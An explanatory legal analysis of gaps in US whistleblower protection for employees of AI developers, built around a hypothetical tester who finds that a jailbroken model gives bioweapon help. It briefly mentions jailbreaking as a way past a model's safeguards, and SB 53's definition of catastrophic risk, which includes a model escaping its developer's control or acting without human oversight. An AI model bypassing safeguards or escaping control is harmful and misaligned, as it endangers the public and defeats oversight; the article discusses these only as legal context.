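# Gaps in US whistleblower law for employees of AI companies

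## How whistleblower law works, and the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter

US whistleblower law protects workers who report wrongdoing, mainly by banning retaliation, which means firing, demoting, threatening or otherwise punishing a worker for making a report. Workers need this ban because US employment is "at will" by default, so an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason that no law forbids. An engineer fired for warning a government agency about an employer's product has a legal claim only if a statute or court-made rule makes that dismissal unlawful.

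The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 gives federal employees something close to a general law. It protects most executive branch workers who report a violation of any law, rule or regulation. According to *Whistleblower Protections* (2026), it also covers reports of gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". That last category is especially important for AI, because a danger can be substantial and specific without being illegal. The Act excludes political appointees and Postal Service staff. According to *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a guide from the House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, no whistleblower statute covers employees of the judicial branch.

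No general federal whistleblower law covers workers at private companies. Congress has instead legislated for one industry or subject at a time. The Congressional Research Service's *Survey of Federal Whistleblower and Anti-Retaliation Laws* reviewed forty federal laws in 2013, eleven of which Congress had enacted after 1999. OSHA, the federal agency for workplace safety, enforces more than 20 such laws, covering subjects such as airlines, pipelines, nuclear plants, food safety, tax and money laundering. None of them is specifically about artificial intelligence. A railroad worker who reports a safety violation can invoke a statute written for railroads, but an AI engineer must rely on laws written for other subjects, such as securities fraud, which may not cover the problem.

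State statutes fill some of the gaps in federal law. Where no statute applies, many state courts let a worker sue over a dismissal that violates a clearly established "public policy". *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research group LawAI, notes that whistleblowing often qualifies for this protection when it serves public safety or law enforcement. But the rule varies by state and depends heavily on how the court reads the facts, so even workers with a lawyer often cannot predict whether the law will protect them when they are deciding whether to report.

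### Four questions that decide a claim

Any claim under a whistleblower statute depends on whom the statute covers, what the worker may report, who may receive the report, and what remedy the statute provides. A protected disclosure is a report for which a statute prohibits retaliation.

Some whistleblower statutes cover only "employees", and define the word to exclude independent contractors and volunteers. LawAI thinks excluding them would be a mistake in AI, because outside testers and auditors are well placed to notice a new risk before anyone in government does.

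Some whistleblower statutes protect only reports that the employer broke a law or regulation, while others also protect reports of dangerous conditions that break none. A worker who turns out to be wrong is usually still protected, because the common standard requires only a belief that was reasonable given the facts known at the time. The belief must still concern something the statute covers. If a statute requires a reasonable belief that a violation occurred, it does not protect an employee who reasonably believes only that a product is dangerous.

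A whistleblower's claim can also fail because of who received the report. Most statutes protect reports to the agency with jurisdiction, many protect reports to a supervisor, and few protect reports to a journalist.

Most of the federal statutes let a worker seek money or reinstatement by complaining to OSHA or suing in federal court, and a few offer substantial rewards for valuable information. Each law has its own filing deadline, which OSHA's *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart* lists in days from the alleged retaliation. A good remedy makes retaliation expensive for the employer, but it comes after the fact, and the worker may still spend months or years without the job.

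### The test case

The test case here, adapted slightly from a LawAI hypothetical, shows where the second question matters. A company that trains some of the most capable AI models runs safety tests on a new one before release. The tests show that a user who bypasses the model's safeguards (known as jailbreaking) can get highly effective help in making a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway. It has broken no law and made no false statements about the results. One of the testers, an ordinary employee, wants to take the results to the government confidentially.

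A federal employee with the same knowledge could be protected for reporting this as a substantial and specific danger, but the tester lacks that protection because they work for a private company. California's general whistleblower statute, which LawAI regards as the most important existing protection for staff at such companies, would not help either because it protects only reports of violations of law.

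Such a release could plausibly break no law. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) discusses a similar case, in which a model can plan devastating cyberattacks and the company also misrepresents its test results in public. Some American criminal laws are so broad that an enterprising prosecutor might make charges stick after a disaster, but before one, the paper calls the illegality "highly uncertain". It cites the precedent of Napster, the music-sharing service founded in 1999. Courts took years to settle whether such services were legal, and by then new sites with slightly different technology had replaced it. An employee who must point to a violation has to guess how a court will eventually rule on a question like this. The tester in the test case has even less to point to than the employee in the paper's example, because the company has not lied.

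### OpenAI's exit agreements

AI whistleblowing first drew wide attention in May 2024, when the news site Vox reported on the exit papers that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was asking departing employees to sign. The papers included a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), which bars a worker from sharing confidential company information. They also included a non-disparagement agreement with no end date, which bars a worker from criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. Jon Christian, relaying the Vox report for the site Futurism, noted that signers could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed.

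Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. At a start-up, equity is often the larger part of a person's pay. One termination letter gave the departing employee 60 days to sign a release or lose the equity, and some of the papers expired after seven days. Refusing could also make equity hard to sell. OpenAI was a private company, so staff could generally turn their equity into cash only at sales it arranged, and it told at least one person who refused that people who did not sign could not take part.

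Daniel Kokotajlo left without signing. In a discussion that simeon_c started on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that the equity he gave up "probably would have been about 85% of my family's net worth at least". He later clarified that for every $85 he gave up, his family had $15 left. He wanted to stay free to criticise the company later, though he did not yet know what he would say and was unsure whether the sacrifice had been worth it. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined.

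OpenAI retreated within days. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised, and on May 23 the company wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. That promise covered people in Kokotajlo's position. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI also dropped the language from its exit papers and released former staff from their non-disparagement obligations, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had made the same promise in return. The release covered only criticism, so it did not free anyone to share confidential information, such as the test results in the test case. The law did not change either, and Bullock and Arnold point out that any other AI company could still propose equally broad terms.

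### The "Right to Warn" letter

Twelve days later, on June 4, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). TIME counted eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

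The "Right to Warn" letter argues that AI companies know much that outsiders do not about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work, but have only weak obligations to share this information with governments and strong financial reasons not to. As long as governments do not oversee the companies effectively, the signatories wrote, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, yet broad confidentiality agreements allow employees to raise concerns only with the very companies that may be failing to act. They added that ordinary whistleblower protections do not solve this because they "focus on illegal activity", while many of the dangers that worried the signatories are not yet regulated.

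They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. to make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity;
2. to set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation;
3. to support open criticism, in public as well as through those channels, as long as staff protect trade secrets;
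4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The letter's fourth principle goes furthest. The signatories accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process where one exists, and should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. Where none exists, they wanted employees to remain free to go to the public.

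LawAI argues for stronger whistleblower protection overall, but it also makes a serious case against protecting every disclosure about advanced models. Under such a law, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring the right employee. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability might also help people who want to use it. Both worries are strongest for disclosures to the public and much weaker for a confidential report to an official, which is the only kind the tester wants to make.

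The letter's other weakness is that it asked companies for promises. A company can adopt such principles and later abandon them, and an employee it then fires faces the same four questions as before.

### What a signed contract does

Even if a legislature passed a statute covering the tester's report, the tester would probably have signed an NDA when they joined, and the company could threaten to sue them for breaching it.

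Often nobody can say in advance whether a court would enforce an NDA against a whistleblower. American law gives great weight to freedom of contract, so adults can usually sign away their rights unless the agreement violates an important public policy. Courts have sometimes refused to enforce NDAs against genuine whistleblowers on public policy grounds. But as LawAI stresses, much of an NDA's effect comes without a court case, because the prospect of being sued by a large company deters people from speaking even when they might win. A cautious legal department that drafts the broadest possible NDA has the same effect, even if the company doesn't intend it.

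In a LessWrong discussion of Kokotajlo's case, one participant defended NDAs as a normal part of working with organisations but thought non-disparagement agreements far more troubling. Another replied that people who have signed NDAs dislike the legal ambiguity and in practice share almost nothing about the organisation. These comments come from one forum, but they give some idea of how people in the field see these agreements, and they fit LawAI's account. A legislature can remove much of the ambiguity by writing into the statute that no contract can waive its protections. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would do this.

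Federal law already limits such contracts for one kind of report. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17 (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*) bars anyone from impeding direct communication with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation. Impeding includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement against such a report. Because the rule applies to any "person", it covers private companies such as OpenAI, not just publicly traded ones.

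In the summer of 2024 OpenAI employees tried to use this rule. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* described a July 1 letter to the SEC's chair on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, which referred to a formal complaint already filed. Their lawyers summarised the allegations in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). They alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that the agreements required employees to keep the unlawful terms secret and to give up the rewards Congress had created for whistleblowers. The lawyers asked the SEC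 to inspect every such contract, fine OpenAI, and make it notify past and current staff of their rights and correct what the lawyers called a culture of secrecy.

They had a precedent. In 2015, in its first case of this sort, the SEC penalised the contractor KBR over the wording of a confidentiality statement, even though KBR agreed to fix the wording and contact employees who had signed it. OpenAI's prompt retreat would therefore not have ruled out a penalty. On August 1, Senator Charles Grassley (2024) asked Altman whether OpenAI had rewritten its agreements, how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023.

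No SEC action against OpenAI over these agreements appears to have become public, but the agency may have investigated, since it generally keeps its investigations confidential. The SEC still enforces the rule. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) describes a settled case from May 22, 2026, in which the SEC fined the retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from blowing the whistle.

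Even complete success at the SEC would have done little for the tester. The rule only preserves employees' ability to report possible securities violations to the SEC. A model's ability to help with biological weapons is not in itself a securities violation, and the tester has no evidence that the company misled its investors.

### Trade secrets

Trade secret law can restrain even an employee who has not signed a confidentiality agreement. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. The method that bypassed the safeguards might well qualify. It is more debatable whether a bad test result alone would qualify, and the tester would have to guess.

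An employee who wrongfully discloses a trade secret risks a civil suit and sometimes prosecution. Under Title 18 of the U.S. Code, trade secret theft carries up to ten years in prison, but the crime requires intent to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner. A tester who gives results to an official has no such intent, so a civil suit is the likelier threat.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives whistleblowers immunity from both if they make the disclosure "in confidence to a Federal, State, or local government official", directly or indirectly, or to an attorney, and do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The immunity also covers contractors and consultants. Employers must mention it in any contract that governs confidential information. An employer that leaves it out cannot collect exemplary damages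 or legal fees from an employee who received no notice.

Even people who meet both conditions may struggle to use the immunity. It covers liability under trade secret law, so it does not clearly bar a claim for breach of an NDA. It also does not excuse obtaining the material unlawfully. The first reported ruling on it, in December 2016, went against the employee. Timothy Loftus had taken documents from his employer, the insurer Unum, and said he had given them to his lawyer to report a violation of law. As Seyfarth Shaw's *Federal Court Rejects Defend Trade Secrets Act Whistleblower Immunity Defense* (2016) recounts, the court treated the immunity as an affirmative defence, which a defendant has to raise and prove, and declined to dismiss the suit at the outset. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017) objects that Congress created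 the immunity to spare whistleblowers the expense and strain of defending such a suit. That seems right as a matter of purpose, because an immunity that a worker can establish only after months of litigation will not reassure many people who are still deciding whether to speak.

The tester would not get as far as Loftus did. A confidential report to a government official easily meets the first condition, but the second requires a suspected violation of law, and the tester suspects none. The word "suspected" leaves some room for error, so a tester who honestly thought the release broke a statute might qualify even if mistaken, but one who knows the release was legal and reports it because it is dangerous does not. If the company then fired the tester, the tester also could not rely on the Act's separate permission to use trade secrets as evidence in a retaliation suit, which covers only people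 who sue over retaliation "for reporting a suspected violation of law".

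## Sarbanes-Oxley, Dodd-Frank and the federal laws for single industries

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 806 (18 U.S.C. 1514A) protects employees of public companies who report fraud. Some AI developers went public in 2026, so the section now covers many people it did not cover when the "Right to Warn" letter appeared.

### Whom and what section 806 covers

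The section, reproduced in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, forbids retaliation by companies whose securities are registered with the SEC or that must file reports with it. The ban also covers subsidiaries whose finances appear in those companies' consolidated statements, and the companies' officers, contractors, subcontractors and agents.

In 2010, Congress extended Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower protection to employees of public companies' subsidiaries. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) recount in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that Senators Patrick Leahy and Charles Grassley, who wrote the original provision, had objected to the Labor Department's narrow readings of it. The department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of a public company.

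The Supreme Court settled a similar dispute in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), holding six to three that section 806 protects the employees of a public company's contractors. The plaintiffs, Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang, worked for private firms that managed Fidelity's mutual funds. The funds were public but, like most mutual funds, had no employees. The dissenters objected that this reading could cover even a babysitter who works for a public company's employee. Some trial courts have since limited *Lawson* to reports of fraud by the public company or fraud that affects its shareholders.

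*Lawson* could help outside testers. If Google hired a private firm to test a model, and the firm fired an engineer for reporting that Google had defrauded its shareholders, the engineer could probably sue the firm. But as Gitau and colleagues point out, evaluators often work with AI developers through unpaid partnerships, and it is unclear whether such a partner is a "contractor".

The section protects only reports of mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud, securities fraud, and violations of any SEC rule or any federal law on fraud against shareholders. It does not cover reports of dangerous products as such. Wire fraud is probably the most flexible category, since it includes most schemes to obtain money by lying over the phone or the internet. The Labor Department's review board held in 2011 that the lie need not concern shareholders, though not every court has agreed. An employee who reports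 that a company used invented safety results to sell a model to hospitals might therefore qualify, but the company in the test case has not lied to anyone.

The report must go to a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, to a member or committee of Congress, or to a supervisor or someone else at the company with authority to investigate. Journalists are not on this list, and in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011) a federal appeals court ruled against two auditors whom Boeing had fired for talking to a Seattle newspaper.

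### Bringing and proving a claim

An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to file a complaint with the Labor Department, where OSHA investigates. If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days of the complaint, and the employee did not cause the delay in bad faith, the employee may start the case over in federal court and request a jury trial.

Section 806 borrows its rules of proof from the aviation whistleblower law. The worker must show that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment, meaning that it played some part. The employer then loses unless it proves by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing without the report. This high standard helps workers because employers usually control the evidence about why they fired someone.

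*Murray v. UBS* (2024) concerned what a worker must prove about the employer's motives. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, said he had reported pressure to slant his research in favour of the bank's trading business. UBS fired him, and a jury awarded him about $900,000. An appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told the jury that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that a worker must show that the report contributed to the employer's decision, but not that the employer acted out of hostility.

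In February 2025 a divided panel of the same appeals court threw out Murray's verdict again, this time because the trial judge had described a contributing factor as one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. The majority reasoned that a report can tend to affect a decision without affecting it, and ordered a new trial. UBS had fired Murray in 2012, so even a worker with a strong case under a favourable standard can spend more than a decade in court.

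An employee who wins gets reinstatement with the same seniority, back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. No contract can waive these rights, and an employer cannot use an agreement signed before the dispute to force the claim into private arbitration.

A separate section of Sarbanes-Oxley makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to retaliate against a person for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. This section applies to private companies too, but the tester has no federal offence to report.

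### Which AI companies are issuers

Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have long been issuers, so Section 806 covers their AI staff, including those at subsidiaries such as Google DeepMind. But courts have generally declined to apply it to people who work abroad, which could exclude DeepMind's many employees in London.

SpaceX became an issuer in June 2026, when it went public and raised $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). It had bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February. Section 806 covers xAI's staff as long as SpaceX includes xAI's finances in its consolidated statements.

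In October 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it had filed a registration statement with the SEC to list on Nasdaq (Anthropic, 2026). The registration had to take effect before Anthropic became an issuer. On November 20, Anthropic announced that it had completed the offering, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Its employees therefore gained section 806's protection only in November 2026.

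OpenAI is the main exception. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have listed its shares or registered them with the SEC. It could become an issuer without a listing, because a company with more than $10 million in assets must generally register a class of shares once 2,000 people hold it, not counting many employees who received their shares as pay. Until OpenAI registers, its employees could try to rely on *Lawson* by arguing that OpenAI is a contractor of Microsoft, which uses its models. Trial courts have limited *Lawson*, so this argument would probably work only for a report of fraud that affects Microsoft's shareholders. Employees of smaller private AI companies are in the same or a worse position.

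### Reporting a safety problem as investor fraud

An employee of an issuer can bring a safety concern under section 806 by reporting that the company misled investors about safety. For example, a company might tell investors that its models passed tests for biological risk when they failed. An employee who reports this to the SEC is reporting possible securities fraud, and the models' danger helps show why the lie would matter to investors.

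A company that says nothing about a danger is harder to accuse of misleading investors than one that lies about it. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence does not violate the SEC's main rule against misleading statements unless it makes something the company did say misleading. Separate SEC regulations require issuers to describe the material factors that make their shares risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Section 806 protects reports about violations of any SEC rule, so a tester at an issuer could argue that a dangerous test result belonged in the company's filings even though the company said nothing false. This is probably the tester's best argument under Sarbanes-Oxley, but it is weak. The tester would need to reasonably believe that the result was material.

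Broad warnings to investors make it harder to claim that a company hid the possibility of disaster from them. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, reports that Anthropic's filing told investors that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. A warning can still mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet on this theory. Alphabet had told them that security problems could harm its business, and allegedly already knew of a flaw that had exposed data from its social network, Google+. By the same reasoning, a company that warns that its models "could" help people make weapons might mislead investors if its own tests have shown that a released model does.

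The employee must also actually believe that the company broke one of the listed laws. The review board does not require workers to name the law in their reports, but a worker who writes only that a model could help terrorists will find it hard to argue later that the memo was a complaint about shareholder fraud. A tester who wants this protection should explain in the report how investors were deceived, ideally after talking to a lawyer. This requirement is a poor fit for someone worried about a biological attack. It also favours employees of companies that make many public claims about safety, because employees of companies that make none have little to report under these laws.

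### Dodd-Frank

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added a second securities law for whistleblowers, 15 U.S.C. 78u-6. If someone voluntarily gives the SEC original information that leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays that person between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected.

The Act also bans retaliation, and its remedies are stronger than those of section 806. A worker who wins receives reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and legal fees, according to the text in the Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2026). The worker can sue directly in federal court within six years of the retaliation or three years of learning the key facts, whichever is later, with an absolute limit of ten years. The SEC must generally keep the whistleblower's identity confidential. The law is weaker than Sarbanes-Oxley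 in one respect, because two federal appeals courts have let employers send Dodd-Frank retaliation claims to arbitration if the worker had signed an arbitration agreement.

Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation applies to any "employer", so it covers OpenAI and every other private AI company. The SEC's antifraud rules also apply to private companies when they sell shares to investors. In 2018 the SEC charged the blood-testing company Theranos, which never went public, with raising more than $700 million through false claims about its technology. An OpenAI employee who told the SEC that the company had lied about safety in a funding round would be reporting a similar kind of fraud.

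The main restriction comes from *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected securities violations. The company fired him before he had told the SEC anything. He also missed the 180-day deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, so he sued under Dodd-Frank. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him because Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC.

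This makes it risky to report internally first, as many companies encourage staff to do. Section 806 still protects an issuer's employee who reports internally. Neither law protects someone at a private company who tells only a manager that investors were misled. To be protected, that person must report to the SEC before the company retaliates.

The tester could report to the SEC, but the test results alone are not enough because Dodd-Frank requires information about a violation of the securities laws. If the company has not misled anyone, the SEC also has no penalty from which to pay a reward.

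### Laws for single industries

Most of the other federal laws also protect reports of violations. The Congressional Research Service compilation lets readers compare their wording.

The nuclear law, part of the Energy Reorganization Act, protects employees who notify their employer of an alleged violation of nuclear law, refuse to take part in one, or testify in a proceeding. It also protects employees who assist in any other action "to carry out the purposes" of the nuclear statutes, which may cover some safety concerns that involve no specific violation. The narrower food law covers reports of anything the employee reasonably believes violates federal food law.

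The aviation law covers reports of actual or alleged violations of federal air safety rules. Congress extended it to aircraft manufacturers in 2020, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. An engineer who thinks a design is dangerous even though it meets every standard still has a weak claim under this wording, much like the tester.

Railway workers have better protection. Since 2007, federal law has forbidden railways to punish an employee for "reporting, in good faith, a hazardous safety or security condition". The employee does not have to identify a broken rule, and this clause, unlike the one on violations, does not list who must receive the report. Federal law also protects miners who complain to the mine operator about an alleged danger.

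The closest parallel to the tester is in the car industry. A 2012 law bars vehicle manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealerships from punishing an employee for telling the employer or the Secretary of Transportation about "any motor vehicle defect". An employee who tests brakes and finds them dangerous can report this to the government without first working out whether selling the car was illegal. No equivalent law protects employees who test AI models. Congress has thus protected some private employees who report dangers that break no law, which weakens any objection that such a rule would be unworkable. But cars have a regulator with long experience of judging defects, and no federal agency has a comparable role for AI models.

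Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act applies to most private employers, including AI companies. It protects employees who complain about health and safety at work, such as exposed wiring in a data centre. Under Labor Department regulations, it does not cover complaints that concern only the safety of the general public. The tester's complaint concerns only public safety, unless the model also endangers the company's own staff at work.

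The remedy under section 11(c) is also weak. A worker has only 30 days to complain to the Labor Department and cannot sue the employer under that section, even if the department decides not to.

### Federal contractors

Two laws for government contractors come closest to protecting the tester. The first, 41 U.S.C. 4712, protects employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grantees. The second, 10 U.S.C. 4701, does the same for employees of Defense Department and NASA contractors. Both protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", the same wording used in the law that protects federal employees.

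The wording suggests that the danger need not be related to the government contract. Section 4712 requires mismanagement, abuse of authority and violations of law to be related to a federal contract or grant, but sets no such condition for dangers. The defence version is clearer because it lists dangers as a separate item and does not mention contracts there. In the 2009 economic stimulus law, Congress protected reports of dangers only if the dangers were "related to the implementation or use of covered funds", and it left that condition out of the later contractor law. A court could still decide that a law about contractors was not meant to cover products that have nothing to do with the government, so a tester would have a safer claim if the government uses the model.

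The tester would also have to show that the danger was substantial and specific. The Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024) explains that, for federal employees, decision-makers judge whether a danger is specific by how likely the harm is and when it might occur, and whether it is substantial by how bad the harm would be. A mere policy disagreement is not enough.

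A biological attack would easily count as a substantial danger. Showing that the danger is specific is harder, because the harm depends on whether someone with bad intentions bypasses the safeguards, obtains materials and carries out the work. The tester's evidence is much stronger than a general fear about AI, since it concerns a particular model that is already available to the public. The tester also needs only a reasonable belief. The tester would have a good argument, though courts have had few chances to apply the phrase to AI.

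Both laws also protect a report only if it goes to Congress, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office, law enforcement, a court, an official who oversees the relevant contract, or a company manager responsible for investigating misconduct. A government office that studies AI risks qualifies only if it fits one of these categories. The tester could lose protection by taking the results to the officials who understand them best, and would be safer sending them to an inspector general or a member of Congress.

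In 2025 the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It described OpenAI's as an "other transaction" agreement, which Congress defines as something other than a contract or grant. A company whose only government work took this form could argue that it is not a contractor under Section 4712. OpenAI also signed through a subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector LLC, so an employee of a different part of the company might have to show that the law covers their employer. Section 4712 also excludes work for intelligence agencies, whose contractors have a separate law that protects disclosures to fewer kinds of recipients.

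A worker who suffers retaliation has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The head of the agency can then order reinstatement, back pay and legal costs. If the agency refuses or takes too long, the worker can sue in federal court.

### The test case under each law

| Law | Does it cover the tester's employer? | Does it protect the tester's report? |
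|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | Yes, if the company is an issuer | Not unless the tester reasonably believes that the company committed a listed fraud or broke an SEC rule |
| Dodd-Frank | Yes | Not unless it concerns a possible securities violation and goes to the SEC |
| Nuclear, aviation and food laws | No | No |
| Railway and motor vehicle laws | No | No, though they protect similar reports in their own industries |
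| Occupational Safety and Health Act, section 11(c) | Yes | No, because the danger is to the public |
| 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Only if it is a federal contractor, subcontractor or grantee | Probably, if the report goes to a listed recipient |
| 10 U.S.C. 4701 | Only if it has a Defense Department or NASA contract, subcontract or grant | Probably, if the report goes to a listed recipient |

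## State law, and the disputes at xAI and OpenAI that test it

Most companies developing the most capable AI models are headquartered in California, so many of their employees can use the state's whistleblower law, California Labor Code section 1102.5. It covers private employers generally, whether or not they are issuers or federal contractors.

### California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 protects employees who have "reasonable cause to believe" they are disclosing a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, it does not require employees to present illegal conduct as investor fraud. The current text, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023), lets employees report to any government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over them, or to a colleague with authority to investigate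 or correct the problem.

Some details of the protection help people who test AI models. It applies even when reporting problems is part of the employee's job. An employer also may not punish someone because it believes that person "may disclose" a violation. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a report counts even if the person who receives it already knows about the violation, which matters at an AI company because managers have often seen the same test results.

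However, the statute does not restrict an employer's actions against employees who breach the confidentiality of "trade secret information", so a company could argue that an employee lost protection by handing over a jailbreaking method. The federal immunity for confidential reports to officials might not help, because it protects people from lawsuits and prosecution, not from dismissal.

As under Sarbanes-Oxley, the employee must meet a contributing-factor test, and the employer's defence must meet a high standard of proof. The California Supreme Court confirmed this in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), which is unrelated to the *Lawson* case about Fidelity.

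Since January 2024, SB 497 has created a presumption of retaliation when an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of a protected report. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497 (Smallwood-Cuevas)* (2023) explains that the employee then has to show only that the employer knew about the report and took action against them. The employer can rebut the presumption by giving a legitimate reason, which the employee can try to show is a pretext. The bill's author argued that workers needed the presumption because they rarely have the evidence, and cited a state report that just over 90 percent of retaliation claims filed with the Labor Commissioner had ended in dismissal. The California Chamber of Commerce and other opponents replied that courts already considered timing.

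The presumption is in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which covers reports made under section 1102.5, as the law firm LCW notes. An employer that violates section 1102.5 can owe the employee a penalty of up to $10,000, in addition to other remedies. Employees who want the state to investigate must generally complain within one year, according to the California Labor Commissioner's *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*.

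California employees can also sue over a dismissal that violates a fundamental public policy, if that policy is based on a constitutional provision, statute or regulation. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), a quality inspector at an aircraft parts maker said the company had fired him for complaining internally that it was shipping parts that had failed inspection. The California Supreme Court let him sue because federal aviation regulations expressed a public policy in favour of safe aircraft. He had to prove only that he had reasonably suspected the company of breaking a regulation, not that it had done so.

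The inspector's job was much like the tester's, but the tester has no equivalent of the aviation regulations to rely on. The tester believes that releasing the model was dangerous, not that it was illegal, so section 1102.5 does not apply. A court might find a relevant public policy in the criminal laws on biological weapons. But those laws target people who knowingly make or supply such weapons, and a court would have to extend them considerably to find a policy against releasing an AI model that could help such people.

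### SB 53 and catastrophic risk

The California Legislature narrowed this gap with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026. The law applies to frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It forbids them to retaliate against certain employees who report that the company is endangering the public, if the danger is "specific and substantial" and comes from a catastrophic risk. The danger does not have to involve a violation of law.

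A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's activities will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information already publicly available in a substantially similar form.

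These conditions exclude some serious dangers. LawAI, discussing an earlier draft, gave the example of a model that provides extremely effective guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. The enacted law has the same gap because its list of weapons does not include conventional explosives.

The legislature also lowered the draft's threshold from 100 casualties to 50 and added contracts to the list of things a developer may not use to prevent a report. The draft had listed only rules, regulations and policies, and LawAI thought those terms probably did not cover an individual nondisclosure agreement. The draft's protection extended to contractors and unpaid advisers, a scope LawAI called "close to ideal", but the enacted law covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This excludes outside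 evaluators, and may exclude a software engineer who happens to see an alarming test result.

A covered employee can report to the California Attorney General, to a federal authority, to a person with authority over them, or to another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The California Office of Emergency Services is not on this list, even though it receives reports of AI safety incidents from companies and the public under SB 53. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law would therefore be safer going to the Attorney General than to that office.

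Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also let covered employees report anonymously within the company. They must update the employee monthly on the investigation and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses of wrongdoing. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use this channel, but needs "reasonable cause" to be protected from retaliation. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly and still have no retaliation claim if the company identified and fired them.

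An employee who sues under SB 53 has the same contributing-factor test as under section 1102.5, and can ask a court for a temporary order before the case ends. The judge must consider whether the alleged retaliation would deter other employees from speaking. It is less clear whether the 90-day presumption applies, because section 98.6 names the chapter that contains 1102.5 but not the chapter SB 53 created. An employee could still rely on section 98.6's broader language, which protects the exercise of "any rights" under the Labor Code.

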